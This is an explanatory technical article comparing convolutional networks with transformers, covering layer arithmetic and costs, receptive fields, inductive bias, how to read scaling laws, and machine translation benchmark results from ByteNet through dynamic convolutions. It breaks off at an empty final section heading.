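# Transformers and convolutional networks: how the two designs differ, how each scales, and which AI results came from which

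## How convolution and self-attention work, and what each costs

Convolutional networks and transformers are two families of artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. Both pass an input made of many parts, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, through a stack of layers that combine information from different parts, but their layers combine it in different ways. Kunihiko Fukushima built a forerunner of the convolutional network in 1979, Yann LeCun's group trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in the 1990s, and from 2012 these networks led image recognition. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer for machine translation, where it beat the best earlier systems with a fraction of the training computation. The transformer has since become the standard design for language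 models and a common one for images and audio.

Researchers also gained far more data and computing power over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from the designs. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) allow in *Dive into Deep Learning* that data and computing may still be the main drivers, even though the transformer has displaced older designs. The first step in separating these influences is to look at what each layer computes.

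A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training runs examples through the function, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A layer takes a sequence of *n* tokens as input. Each token is one unit of the input, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image, held as a vector of *d* numbers. The number *d* is the network's width, which was 512 in the first transformer. The incoming vectors are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the outgoing ones are $y_1, \dots, y_n$.

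### Convolution

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of neighbouring inputs:

$$y_i = \sum_{j} W_j\, x_{i+j}$$

Here *j* runs over *k* neighbouring offsets. With *k* = 3 the offsets are −1, 0 and 1, so $y_i$ combines the token at position *i* with the one before it and the one after it. Each $W_j$ is a learned *d* × *d* weight matrix, and the *k* matrices together form the kernel. For images, the window is a square of *k* × *k* pixels and each offset has two coordinates, but the formula is otherwise the same.

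A kernel with weights −1, 0 and 1 subtracts each position's left neighbour from its right one. For the input 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the result is 0 in the flat stretches and 1 at the two positions beside the jump, so this kernel detects edges. The network learns hundreds of such kernels per layer during training.

A convolution is more restricted than a layer in which every input number feeds every output number. It is local, meaning that $y_i$ depends only on the *k* inputs in its window, and it shares weights, meaning that the matrices $W_j$ are the same at every position *i*. For 50 tokens of width 512, an unrestricted layer has (50 × 512)² weights, about 655 million. Locality with *k* = 3, but with separate weights at each position, reduces this to about 39 million. Weight sharing reduces it further to 3 × 512² = 786,432, regardless of input length.

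Weight sharing also gives convolution a symmetry called translation equivariance: shifting the input shifts the output by the same number of places and, except at the boundaries, doesn't otherwise change it. In the example, moving the jump one place to the right moves the detected edge one place to the right. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) gives the general definition that a function *f* is equivariant when transforming the input has a known, corresponding effect on the output, $f(g \cdot x) = \rho(g) f(x)$. It is invariant when the output does not change at all. A cat detector should be invariant to shifts, because a cat's position doesn't affect whether the picture contains one, but the earlier layers that locate whiskers and ears should be equivariant.

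### Self-attention

A self-attention layer also outputs weighted sums, but over the whole sequence, and it calculates the weights afresh for every input:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\, V x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The layer multiplies each token's vector by each of three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $V x_i$. (A bare *k* is still the kernel size; *k* with a subscript is a key.) Zhang and colleagues explain the names by comparison with a database, where a query for the surname "Li" finds the matching key and returns the value stored under it, a first name. Attention instead compares the query with every key and returns a weighted sum of all the values, giving better matches more weight.

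The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The softmax, the expression with the exponentials, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose queries and keys have $d_k$ = 4 numbers and a query's dot products with three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the weights would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, much closer to picking a single token. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. When scores are very large, small changes in them barely affect the softmax's output, so the gradients used in training become very small.

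A layer usually runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values. The first transformer had 8 heads of width 64 in each layer. The layer joins their outputs into one vector of width 512 and multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix. Having several heads lets a token gather different information separately instead of in a single average. For example, one head can put its weight on the previous word while another puts it on the verb.

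The two designs differ mainly in where their weights come from. A convolution's weights stay fixed after training and depend only on relative position, so the same matrix applies to the token one place to the left, whatever that token is. An attention layer's $a_{ij}$ depend on the tokens themselves, so "bank" can draw heavily on "river" in one sentence and on "loan" in another, wherever those words stand. The rule for computing these weights stays fixed after training. The survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021) treats this contrast between filters computed for each input and fixed filters as the main one. A convolutional network can still respond to context because it applies nonlinear functions between its layers, but it has to build up that response over several layers.

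In *CoAtNet*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared the formulas for convolution and self-attention to design a network that uses both. They expected self-attention's input-dependent weights to make complicated relations between positions easier to capture, but also to increase the risk of overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples) when data are scarce.

### Where position comes from

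The attention formula doesn't take token order into account. Shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would yield the same three vectors in a different order. Convolution does take order into account, because each of its matrices applies to a specific offset.

Transformers therefore need position encodings. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector to each token's vector, made of sines and cosines of the token's position with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 × 2π. For any fixed distance between two positions, the encoding of the later one is a linear function of the encoding of the earlier one, and they hoped this would help the network learn to attend by relative position. They also tried learned encodings and got nearly identical results.

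Encodings of this kind are absolute: they mark position 17 as position 17. That costs the network its translation equivariance, because the same phrase has different vectors at the start of a text and in the middle. Relative encodings avoid this by adding to each score a learned number that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. In the version that Dai and colleagues chose, the weight is

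$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(x_i \cdot x_j + w_{i-j}\right)}{\sum_{l} \exp\left(x_i \cdot x_l + w_{i-l}\right)}$$

with queries and keys left out for simplicity. The term $w_{i-j}$ acts like a convolution kernel as long as the whole input, and the term $x_i \cdot x_j$ supplies the dependence on content. Which one dominates depends on their sizes, which training sets.

### What the two designs share

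Much of a transformer consists of small feed-forward networks, one after each attention layer. Each network processes every position separately with the same weights. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to widen it from 512 to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to bring it back to 512. Vaswani and colleagues describe this as two convolutions with kernel size 1. Many modern convolutional networks have the same step, including the fourfold widening.

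Both designs also use residual connections and normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. Residual connections made very deep convolutional networks trainable before transformers existed. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range.

Convolutional and attention layers both compute all their outputs at once during training. This also works when a network learns to predict the next word, as long as the designer keeps later words out of each prediction, either by using a convolution kernel that covers only earlier positions or by setting the attention scores of later positions to minus infinity. Recurrent networks, the main design for text before 2017, process tokens one after another, so a sequence of *n* tokens takes *n* steps that cannot run in parallel. Parallel training explains why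 convolutional networks and transformers both overtook recurrent networks on modern chips, but it gives neither an advantage over the other.

### The cost of a layer

A layer's work can be measured by counting the multiplications in one pass. A full convolution applies *k* matrices of size *d* × *d* at each of *n* positions, which takes *knd²* multiplications. Attention takes 4*nd²* to apply its four matrices, *n²d* to compute a score for every pair of tokens, and another *n²d* to average the values with the resulting weights, for a total of 4*nd²* + 2*n²d*. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide for engineers *How To Scale Your Model*, gives 24*nd²* + 12*n²d* operations per sequence in training. This is six times the count above because it includes the addition that comes with each multiplication, and because training takes about three times the work of a forward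 pass.

For *d* = 512 and *k* = 3 the formulas give:

| Layer | Multiplications | *n* = 50 | *n* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full convolution | *knd²* | 39 million | 79 billion |
| Separable convolution | *knd* + *nd²* | 13 million | 26 billion |
| Attention: four matrices | 4*nd²* | 52 million | 105 billion |
| Attention: scores and averaging | 2*n²d* | 3 million | 10.2 trillion |
| Attention: total | 4*nd²* + 2*n²d* | 55 million | 10.3 trillion |

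For a sentence of 50 tokens, the two layers take roughly the same number of multiplications, 39 million for convolution and 55 million for attention. For a text of 100,000 tokens, attention takes about 130 times as many as convolution, nearly all of them to compute the pairwise scores and averages.

"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, contains the best-known comparison, but it is misleading for short inputs. It lists attention at order *n²d* and convolution at order *knd²*, which leaves out attention's four matrix multiplications. At 50 tokens, these formulas give 1.3 million multiplications for attention and 39 million for convolution, a factor of about 30, but attention actually needs about 40% more than convolution. The omission matters little for very long sequences, where the quadratic term dominates, but at sentence length the omitted multiplications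 make up almost all of attention's total.

The quadratic part of attention takes more computation than the four matrices only when *n* exceeds 2*d*, which is 1,024 tokens at width 512. How To Scale Your Model puts the threshold at about 8*d* when the feed-forward network is included, assuming that network has three matrices. That is about 4,000 tokens at width 512 and about 65,000 at width 8,192. Large models are wide, so at a given length the quadratic term accounts for less of their computation than the usual warnings suggest. In memory, a table of 100,000 × 100,000 scores has ten billion entries per head. Flash Attention works through the table in pieces and never stores all of it, though the number of multiplications stays quadratic.

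The quadratic term in attention becomes a problem even for small images. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, too many for an ordinary network to treat each one as a token. Dividing the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels leaves 196 tokens, few enough that the attention scores take little compute.

The separable convolution in the table filters each of the *d* numbers in a vector separately along the sequence, then mixes them with a kernel of size 1. This takes a third as much computation as the full convolution here. Vaswani and colleagues note that even a separable convolution whose kernel spans the entire sequence needs the same order of computation as an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. Seen this way, much of attention's computation comes from covering every position, rather than from attention itself.

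### Reach

Using little computation per layer is less of an advantage if a network needs many layers to connect distant parts of the input. An output's receptive field is the part of the input that can influence it. With *k* = 3, a first-layer output depends on three inputs and a second-layer output on five. *Self-Attention and Positional Encoding*, a chapter of the online book Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this case, with the first and fifth tokens influencing the same output after two layers. Each further layer adds two more inputs, so two words 100 places apart first influence a common output after 50 layers. In a text generator, whose kernel covers the current token and the two before it, that output can be at the later word's position. With a centred kernel, it is halfway between the two words.

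Dilated convolutions leave gaps between the inputs that the kernel covers. With a kernel of width 3, if the spacing between inputs doubles from layer to layer (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32), six layers span 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 126 places, enough to connect tokens 100 places apart. If the spacing triples instead, five layers are enough. Self-attention can connect tokens at any distance in one layer, because every pair of tokens has its own weight.

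| To link two words 100 places apart | Layers | Multiplications (about 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolution, *k* = 3 | 50 | 3.9 billion |
| Dilated convolution, *k* = 3 | 6 | 470 million |
| Self-attention | 1 | 115 million |

At this length, attention connects two distant words with the fewest multiplications, though each attention layer takes more than each convolution. At 100,000 tokens, dilated convolutions take fewer. Sixteen layers span the whole sequence with about 1.3 trillion multiplications, roughly an eighth of what one attention layer needs. Spanning the sequence doesn't guarantee that such a network could find one specific earlier item, as long texts require.

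These layer counts are minimums. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much each input affects an output. They found a bell-shaped pattern that fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field, with inputs near the centre having much more effect than those at the edge. Two words that barely fit inside the same window therefore have little influence on each other. Attention also has a weakness, because averaging over many positions blurs them together. Vaswani and colleagues introduced multiple heads partly to counteract this.

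### Attention can reproduce a convolution

Although the two formulas look different, a self-attention layer with *k*² heads and relative position encodings can express any convolution with a *k* × *k* kernel, as Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved in *On the Relationship Between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*. On a one-dimensional sequence, *k* heads are enough for a kernel of width *k*.

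The proof constructs a convolution out of attention heads. It sets the query and key matrices that act on content to zero, so that the scores depend on position alone. Each head is assigned one offset Δ from the kernel's window, and its score for a pixel at offset δ is $-\alpha(\lVert \delta - \Delta \rVert^2 + c)$, where *c* is a constant. As α grows, the softmax concentrates the weight on the pixel at Δ, where the score is highest. At α = 46, the value suggested in the paper, each of the nearest other pixels gets about 10⁻²⁰ of the weight. The head then multiplies the pixel at Δ by a learned matrix, as one term $W_j x_{i+j}$ of a convolution does. Nine heads, one per offset, add up to a 3 × 3 convolution.

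Self-attention can fully match convolution only if its heads are as wide as the output, and such a layer needs considerably more computation than a standard one. In the usual arrangement, eight heads of width 64 share a width of 512, so each head can reproduce only kernel matrices of rank 64 or less.

Cordonnier and colleagues also tested whether trained layers come close to this construction. They trained a network of six attention layers, with nine heads each, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The heads started at random offsets and moved during training into a grid around the pixel being computed, close together in the early layers and further apart in the deeper ones. With scores based only on position, the network matched the 93.8% accuracy of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, but needed 6.2 billion operations per image, compared with ResNet18's 1.1 billion.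 A version with more flexible learned position scores reached 91.8%. The version closest to an ordinary transformer, which also used content, reached only 87.1% with more than twice the parameters. They attribute this to its size, which made it harder to train. They did not tune any of the networks for accuracy, so the gap is weak evidence about attention in general. It does show that training may not find a good solution even when a layer can express one.

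In *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended the proof to patches, the usual input to image transformers. For pixels, they showed that *k*² heads are both necessary and sufficient, so a 5 × 5 convolution takes 25 heads. For patches, nine heads are enough for any kernel narrower than twice the patch, because every pixel the kernel uses lies in the patch or one of its eight neighbours. A common image transformer has 12 heads, so the result applies to networks in use. The construction needs an attention score that is independent of content, so it does not cover transformers that have only absolute position encodings.

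A single convolution, however, cannot in general reproduce an attention layer, because a convolution is a linear function of its input, while an attention layer multiplies together quantities computed from the input.

### Inductive bias

Li and colleagues proved that attention can do everything that convolution does. They concluded that image transformers do badly on small datasets because they generalise poorly to examples outside the training set, not because of limits on what the network can express. They tested this by training a network with convolutions in place of attention, converting it into the equivalent transformer, and continuing to train. With little data, this worked much better than starting a transformer from random weights.

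The conversion supplies an inductive bias, an assumption that favours some solutions before the network has been trained on any data. Convolution's bias is that nearby inputs are related and that a pattern useful in one place is useful everywhere. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes hard biases, which rule solutions out, from soft ones, which only prefer some over others. Convolution has a hard bias because no setting of its weights can break locality within a layer. A transformer can learn the same regularities but does not have to. The paper argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since a network with a soft preference can generalise well and still fit data that depart from that preference. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* gives an example from particle physics, where the underlying collisions obey an exact symmetry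 but detector effects break it in the recorded data, so a network that strictly enforces the symmetry can be too rigid.

The counterargument is that a more flexible network needs more training data. Dai and colleagues tested this with five networks that were similar in size and computation. One was a transformer with relative position scores that cut the image into patches at the start. The other four shrank the image gradually over several stages, using convolution in the early stages and attention in zero, one, two or three of the later ones. On 1.3 million training images, networks with more convolution had a smaller gap between training and test performance, and the pure transformer had a much larger gap than the others. On more than 300 million images, the networks with two or three attention stages performed best, followed by the pure transformer, and the all-convolution network performed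 worst.

That fits the account of bias and data well, but the pure transformer also differed from the other networks in its abrupt first step, which the paper suggests lost fine detail. Its poor result on the smaller dataset therefore can't be attributed entirely to attention. The all-convolution network and the one with a single attention stage generalised about equally well, and adding a third attention stage brought no gain even on the large dataset.

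*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) notes that the training algorithm, like the architecture, introduces bias, through its optimiser, loss and penalties on complicated solutions. Two networks trained with different recipes therefore differ in more than their architecture.

### Reading a scaling law

Comparisons at one size can mislead if one design is better small and the other better large. Researchers therefore train a design at many sizes and fit a curve, a scaling law. A basic form, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

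$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the loss on unseen data and *C* is a resource: training compute, the amount of data, or the number of parameters. $L_\infty$ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. For text some loss always remains, because nobody can predict every next word. *A* sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α tells how fast the excess over the floor shrinks. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, the excess loss is a straight line with slope −α.

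The smaller the exponent α, the more compute it takes to reduce the excess loss. At α = 0.1, ten times the compute removes about 21% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the compute. At α = 0.5, halving it takes only four times the compute.

Suppose two designs have the same floor and the same exponent, but one has an *A* that is 10% lower. At α = 0.1, the other design needs about 2.9 times the compute to match it at every scale. That is a real saving, but a larger compute budget can make up for it. If the exponents differ, the compute ratio grows with scale, and the design with the larger exponent eventually performs better even if it starts out behind. A claim that one architecture "scales better" is properly a claim about exponents, so a comparison at one size does not settle it.

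Some scaling laws predict loss from both model size and training data. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) lists many variants, including $L(N, D) = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data and *E* is the loss floor. The *N* term is the error from a model that is too small, and the *D* term is the error from too few examples. A helpful inductive bias would probably reduce mainly the *D* term, and greater capacity mainly the *N* term.

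Exponents are less reliable than they look, mainly because they depend on the floor. If a loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 when compute grows tenfold, the exponent is 0.08 with a floor of zero, but 0.30 with a floor of 2.0, because the excess loss has halved. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for six Pythia language models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and increased the average squared error of the fit almost tenfold. Estimating the floor doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) warns that a fitted floor is not a measurement of the true one, since a higher floor with a steeper curve can fit the data about as well as a lower floor with a shallower curve.

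*From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local descriptions because the slope of any fitted curve can change outside the range of the experiments. Exponents for a convolutional network and a transformer are comparable only if the fits cover similar ranges and handle the loss floor in the same way, and if both networks had equally good training recipes.

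## Machine translation, 2016 to 2019: convolutional translators and the first transformer

Convolution and self-attention first competed directly in machine translation. The recurrent networks that led the field in 2016 read a sentence one word at a time, and several groups wanted a design that could process all the words at once. Two of these designs, ByteNet and ConvS2S, used convolutions. The transformer outscored both in 2017. It differed from them in several ways besides self-attention, which people often credit for its success, and researchers spent the next few years working out how much each difference mattered.

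In a neural translator, an encoder turns the source sentence into one vector per token, and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already written. Information therefore has to flow among the source tokens, among the tokens of the translation, and from the encoder to the decoder. Recurrent translators already used attention to pass information from the encoder to the decoder. At each step, the decoder took an average of the encoder's vectors, weighted by their relevance.

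### How BLEU scores a translation

Researchers compared translators mainly by BLEU, a score that measures how many short runs of words a machine translation shares with a human one:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right)\left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the machine translation's *n*-word runs that also occur in the human translation, and *c* and *r* are the lengths of the machine and human translations. The first factor penalises translations that are too short. Suppose the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine translation is "the cat sat on a mat". Five of its six words match, as do three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four. The lengths are equal, so the score is (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4), or 0.54. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set and multiply the score by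 100.

A correct translation that uses different words from the reference gets a low BLEU score, and a strong English-German system trained only on the standard benchmark data typically scored between 25 and 30 in these years. Small differences between papers mean little, because processing the output differently can also change the score. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) found in *The Best of Both Worlds* that cleaning up punctuation and re-splitting the output into words raised BLEU by about 0.6 without any change to the network. Unless noted otherwise, the scores below are for WMT 2014 English-German, a public benchmark with about 4.5 million training sentence pairs.

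### ByteNet and ConvS2S

*Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) introduced ByteNet, a Google DeepMind model built from dilated convolutions with kernel size 3, with 30 blocks in the encoder and 30 in the decoder. The spacing between each convolution's inputs grows from 1 to 16 over five blocks, then restarts at 1. ByteNet has no attention. Its encoder produces 1.2 vectors per source character, because German sentences tend to be longer than English ones, and the decoder reads the vector at its own position. If a German word is in a different position from the English word it translates, the convolutions have to carry the information there.

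ByteNet scored 23.75, just below the 24.61 of GNMT, Google's recurrent translator. But ByteNet worked on single characters, while GNMT worked on pieces of words. A version of GNMT that also worked on characters scored 22.62, so using pieces of words raised GNMT's score by about two points, more than the original gap between GNMT and ByteNet.

Facebook's researchers moved to convolution in two steps. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2016), in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced only the encoder and kept a recurrent decoder. Their model scored 24.2 on the 2015 English-German test, about level with a fully recurrent network's 24.1. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, replaced the decoder as well and named the new network ConvS2S.

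The encoder and decoder of ConvS2S have 15 layers each, 13 with kernel size 3 and the last two with kernel size 1. Every convolution produces two vectors, *A* and *B*, and the layer outputs $A \otimes \sigma(B)$, where σ maps each number in *B* to a value between 0 and 1 and ⊗ multiplies the vectors number by number. *B* therefore acts as a gate that controls how much of *A* passes through. In the English-French version, an output can draw on only about 25 words.

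Every decoder layer in ConvS2S also has attention to the encoder. The calculation is nearly the same as in a transformer, but it uses a single head and doesn't divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. In a smaller version with five decoder layers, attention in all five gave 21.63 BLEU, compared with 20.24 to 21.31 when only one layer had it, and training slowed by just 4%. Both models therefore use attention to connect the two sentences, but ConvS2S uses convolution instead of self-attention to exchange information between tokens within each sentence.

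### The transformer's scores

The transformer that Vaswani and colleagues published a few weeks after ConvS2S uses attention within the encoder, within the decoder, and between the two. Each of its six encoder layers has self-attention followed by a feed-forward network. Each of the six decoder layers has self-attention over the translation so far, then attention to the encoder's output, then a feed-forward network. The larger version doubles the width to 1,024 and has 213 million parameters instead of 65 million.

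| System | Within each sentence | Decoder to encoder | BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | Dilated convolution | Same position | 23.75 | Not given |
| GNMT | Recurrent layers | Attention, one head | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | Gated convolution | Attention, one head | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, base | Self-attention | Attention, 8 heads | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
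| Transformer, big | Self-attention | Attention, 16 heads | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English-to-German translation, the base transformer scored 2.1 BLEU points higher than ConvS2S with about a third of the training computation. The big transformer scored another 1.1 points higher but used about seven times as much computation as the base model.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the training figures by multiplying the number of GPUs by the training time and by an assumed speed for each type of chip. ConvS2S trained for 18.5 days on one GPU rated at 6 trillion operations per second, which comes to 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The base transformer trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs rated at 9.5 trillion each. The estimates therefore depend partly on how well each program used its hardware.

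Chen and colleagues at Google later trained the systems in the same software framework and on the same type of GPU. Their ConvS2S scored 25.0 and their base transformer 27.3, both close to the published scores. ConvS2S needed 640 GPU-hours and the transformer 272, a ratio of 2.4, compared with 2.9 in the 2017 estimates. The published gap was therefore real, at least for the two systems as their inventors had designed them.

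On the larger English-French dataset, with 36 million sentence pairs, the base transformer took less computation to train than ConvS2S but did not translate better. In the 2017 paper it scored 38.1 to ConvS2S's 40.46, with about one forty-fifth of the computation. The big transformer scored higher than ConvS2S with roughly a sixth of the computation. When Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison, ConvS2S and the base transformer scored almost the same, at 39.5 and 39.4, but ConvS2S took ten times as many GPU-hours. They did little tuning of ConvS2S on this task because it trained so slowly.

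### Cost, parallel computation and path length

Vaswani and colleagues gave three arguments for self-attention: it takes little computation per layer, it runs in parallel, and it connects any two positions in one step.

The argument about computation needs the correction made earlier, since its formula leaves out attention's four matrix multiplications. The base transformer did take less arithmetic than ConvS2S. Chen and colleagues counted 6.2 billion operations for one pass over a pair of 50-token sentences, compared with 15.7 billion for ConvS2S. The difference comes from the number and width of the layers. The transformer has six layers in each half, while ConvS2S has 15 and widens the last five, to 768 and then to 2,048. At the same width of 512, a transformer encoder layer takes more arithmetic than a ConvS2S one. It takes about 12*nd²* multiplications, of which 8*nd²* goes to the feed-forward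 network. A ConvS2S encoder layer takes about 6*nd²*, because gating doubles the output of an ordinary 3*nd²* convolution.

Transformers and convolutional networks both compute in parallel, and Kalchbrenner and colleagues had already claimed this as an advantage of ByteNet over recurrent networks.

That leaves path length, the number of layers a signal must cross between two words. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make distant relations easier to learn. Kalchbrenner and colleagues, and Gehring and colleagues, had already made the same argument for convolution over recurrence. Tang, Müller and colleagues tested it in *Why Self-Attention?* (2018). They used the same toolkit to train a recurrent network, ConvS2S and a transformer, each with eight layers. They then tested each network on pairs of German translations that differed only in whether the verb agreed with its subject.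 A network passed if it assigned the correct translation the higher probability.

For subjects more than ten words from their verbs, the transformer was right 97.1% of the time, the recurrent network 95.1% and ConvS2S 84.9%. Path length alone does not explain this ranking, because the recurrent network has the longest path between distant words, yet it beat ConvS2S. A stronger recurrent network reached 96.3% and equalled or beat the transformer at distances of 13 words and more. ConvS2S also did worse than the recurrent network on pairs that fitted inside its convolutional window.

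Widening the kernel from 3 to 7 raised ConvS2S's accuracy on long-distance agreement to 91.3% but lowered its BLEU from 23.9 to 23.3. BLEU compares sequences of at most four words, so it barely measures agreement across a long sentence. The transformer scored 26.7 BLEU, and Tang and colleagues found evidence that its lead may come more from handling word meaning than from agreement. On a test of ambiguous German nouns such as *Schlange*, which can mean snake or queue, the transformer did distinctly better than both other networks.

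### Moving the transformer's parts into other networks

The transformer came with several techniques that also work without self-attention, including multi-head attention from decoder to encoder and label smoothing, which trains the network to leave a little probability for words other than the correct one. On Vaswani and colleagues' development set, using one head instead of eight lowered the BLEU score by 0.9, and dropping label smoothing lowered it by 0.5.

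Chen and colleagues added these techniques, along with layer normalisation and a different way of coordinating the GPUs, to a recurrent translator. It scored 28.5, while their big transformer, with almost the same number of parameters, scored 27.9. Removing multi-head attention lowered the recurrent network's English-French score by 0.6 points, and removing label smoothing lowered it by 0.7. A translator could therefore match the transformer without self-attention, but this one was recurrent, so its training could not run in parallel along the sentence.

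Domhan (2018), at Amazon, ran the corresponding experiment for convolution in *How Much Attention Do You Need?* Domhan wrote a small language for describing translation networks and used it to turn a simple convolutional translator into a transformer one part at a time. Every network had six encoder and six decoder blocks and used label smoothing. The scores below are averages over three training runs, which usually differed by 0.1 to 0.3 points. There were 5.9 million training pairs for the 2017 English-German test, 4.5 million for Latvian-English, and 200,000 for an English-German set of transcribed talks.

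| Network | English-German | Latvian-English | Small English-German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, one-head attention to the encoder | 23.9 | 15.4 | 23.6 |
| + layer normalisation | 24.3 | 16.0 | 24.3 |
| + several attention heads | 24.9 | 16.1 | 24.2 |
| + feed-forward networks | 26.9 | 16.4 | 25.3 |
| Transformer (self-attention replaces convolution) | 27.6 | 18.5 | 25.4 |

On English-German, the convolutional network closed 3.0 points of its 3.7-point gap with the transformer without using self-attention. Starting from gated convolutions, as in ConvS2S, it closed 1.8 points of a 2.6-point gap. The feed-forward networks gave by far the biggest improvement. Some of that may be due to size, because an encoder layer with kernel size 3 has about 3*d²* weights and the feed-forward network adds 8*d²*.

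On Latvian-English, by contrast, the borrowed parts added one point, and replacing convolution with self-attention added two more. Domhan doesn't explain the difference between the language pairs. On the small dataset, the convolutional network tied with the transformer.

Domhan also replaced self-attention with convolution in one half of the transformer at a time. With self-attention in the encoder and convolution in the decoder, the network scored 27.6 on English-German, the same as the full transformer. The reverse combination scored 26.6. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with recurrent layers on English-French, where a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.1 and the reverse combination scored 39.9. Self-attention evidently helps more in the encoder than in the decoder. When Domhan removed the decoder's self-attention without replacing it, so that each decoder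 position had access only to the previous word, its own position and the source sentence, the network still scored 25.3.

### Lightweight and dynamic convolutions

Domhan's convolutions covered only three tokens. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions*, designed wider ones that needed less computation and could directly replace self-attention. They kept the rest of the big transformer, including the attention from decoder to encoder.

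A lightweight convolution takes a weighted average of the neighbouring tokens, using learned weights normalized by a softmax. The 1,024 numbers in a token's vector fall into 16 groups, and all the numbers in a group share the same weights. A kernel that spans 7 tokens therefore has 16 × 7 = 112 weights, where a full convolution would have 7.3 million. Nearly all the layer's parameters are in the matrices that mix each token's own numbers before and after the averaging. Because the kernels have so few weights, they can span many tokens, and they widen from 3 tokens in the first layer to 31 in the upper ones.

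A dynamic convolution calculates the averaging weights afresh at each position. For one group of numbers, and leaving out the surrounding matrices, it computes

$$y_i = \sum_{j} s_j(x_i)\, x_{i+j}, \qquad s(x_i) = \operatorname{softmax}(Q\, x_i)$$

where *Q* is a learned matrix with one row for each place in the kernel. In self-attention, the weight that token *i* gives to another token depends on both of them. Here it depends on token *i* and the distance alone. The word "bank" can choose to look three places back, but the choice cannot depend on whether the word there is "river". Skipping these comparisons makes the work grow in proportion to sentence length instead of its square.

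On the test set, the lightweight version scored 28.9 and the dynamic version 29.7. Both beat the 28.4 of the 2017 transformer. But researchers had retrained the big transformer in 2018 and reached 29.3 with nearly the same number of parameters, so about 0.9 points of improvement had come from better training alone. The fairer comparison is the one in which Wu and colleagues changed only the self-attention layer. They trained each network three times and averaged the scores on the 2013 development set:

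| Layer within each sentence | BLEU | Sentences translated per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full convolution, kernel 3 | 25.9 | 68 |
| Separable convolution, kernel 3 | 26.1 | 67 |
| Separable convolution, kernels 3 to 31 | 26.4 | 63 |
| Lightweight convolution | 26.6 | 64 |
| Dynamic convolution | 26.9 | 63 |
| Self-attention, limited to windows of 3 to 31 | 26.9 | 55 |
| Self-attention, whole sentence | 26.9 | 52 |

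Limiting self-attention to the same windows as the convolutions did not lower its score, which counts against the idea that unlimited reach explains its success in translating sentences. Wider, separable kernels closed half of the one-point gap between a narrow convolution and self-attention, and making the weights depend on the current token closed the last 0.3 points. Scores vary by 0.1 to 0.3 between runs, so the small steps in the middle of the table are uncertain, but the full rise from 25.9 to 26.9 is not. On Chinese-English translation, dynamic convolution beat self-attention by 0.6 points, and it did slightly better at summarising news articles of up to 400 words.

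### Whether the result carries over

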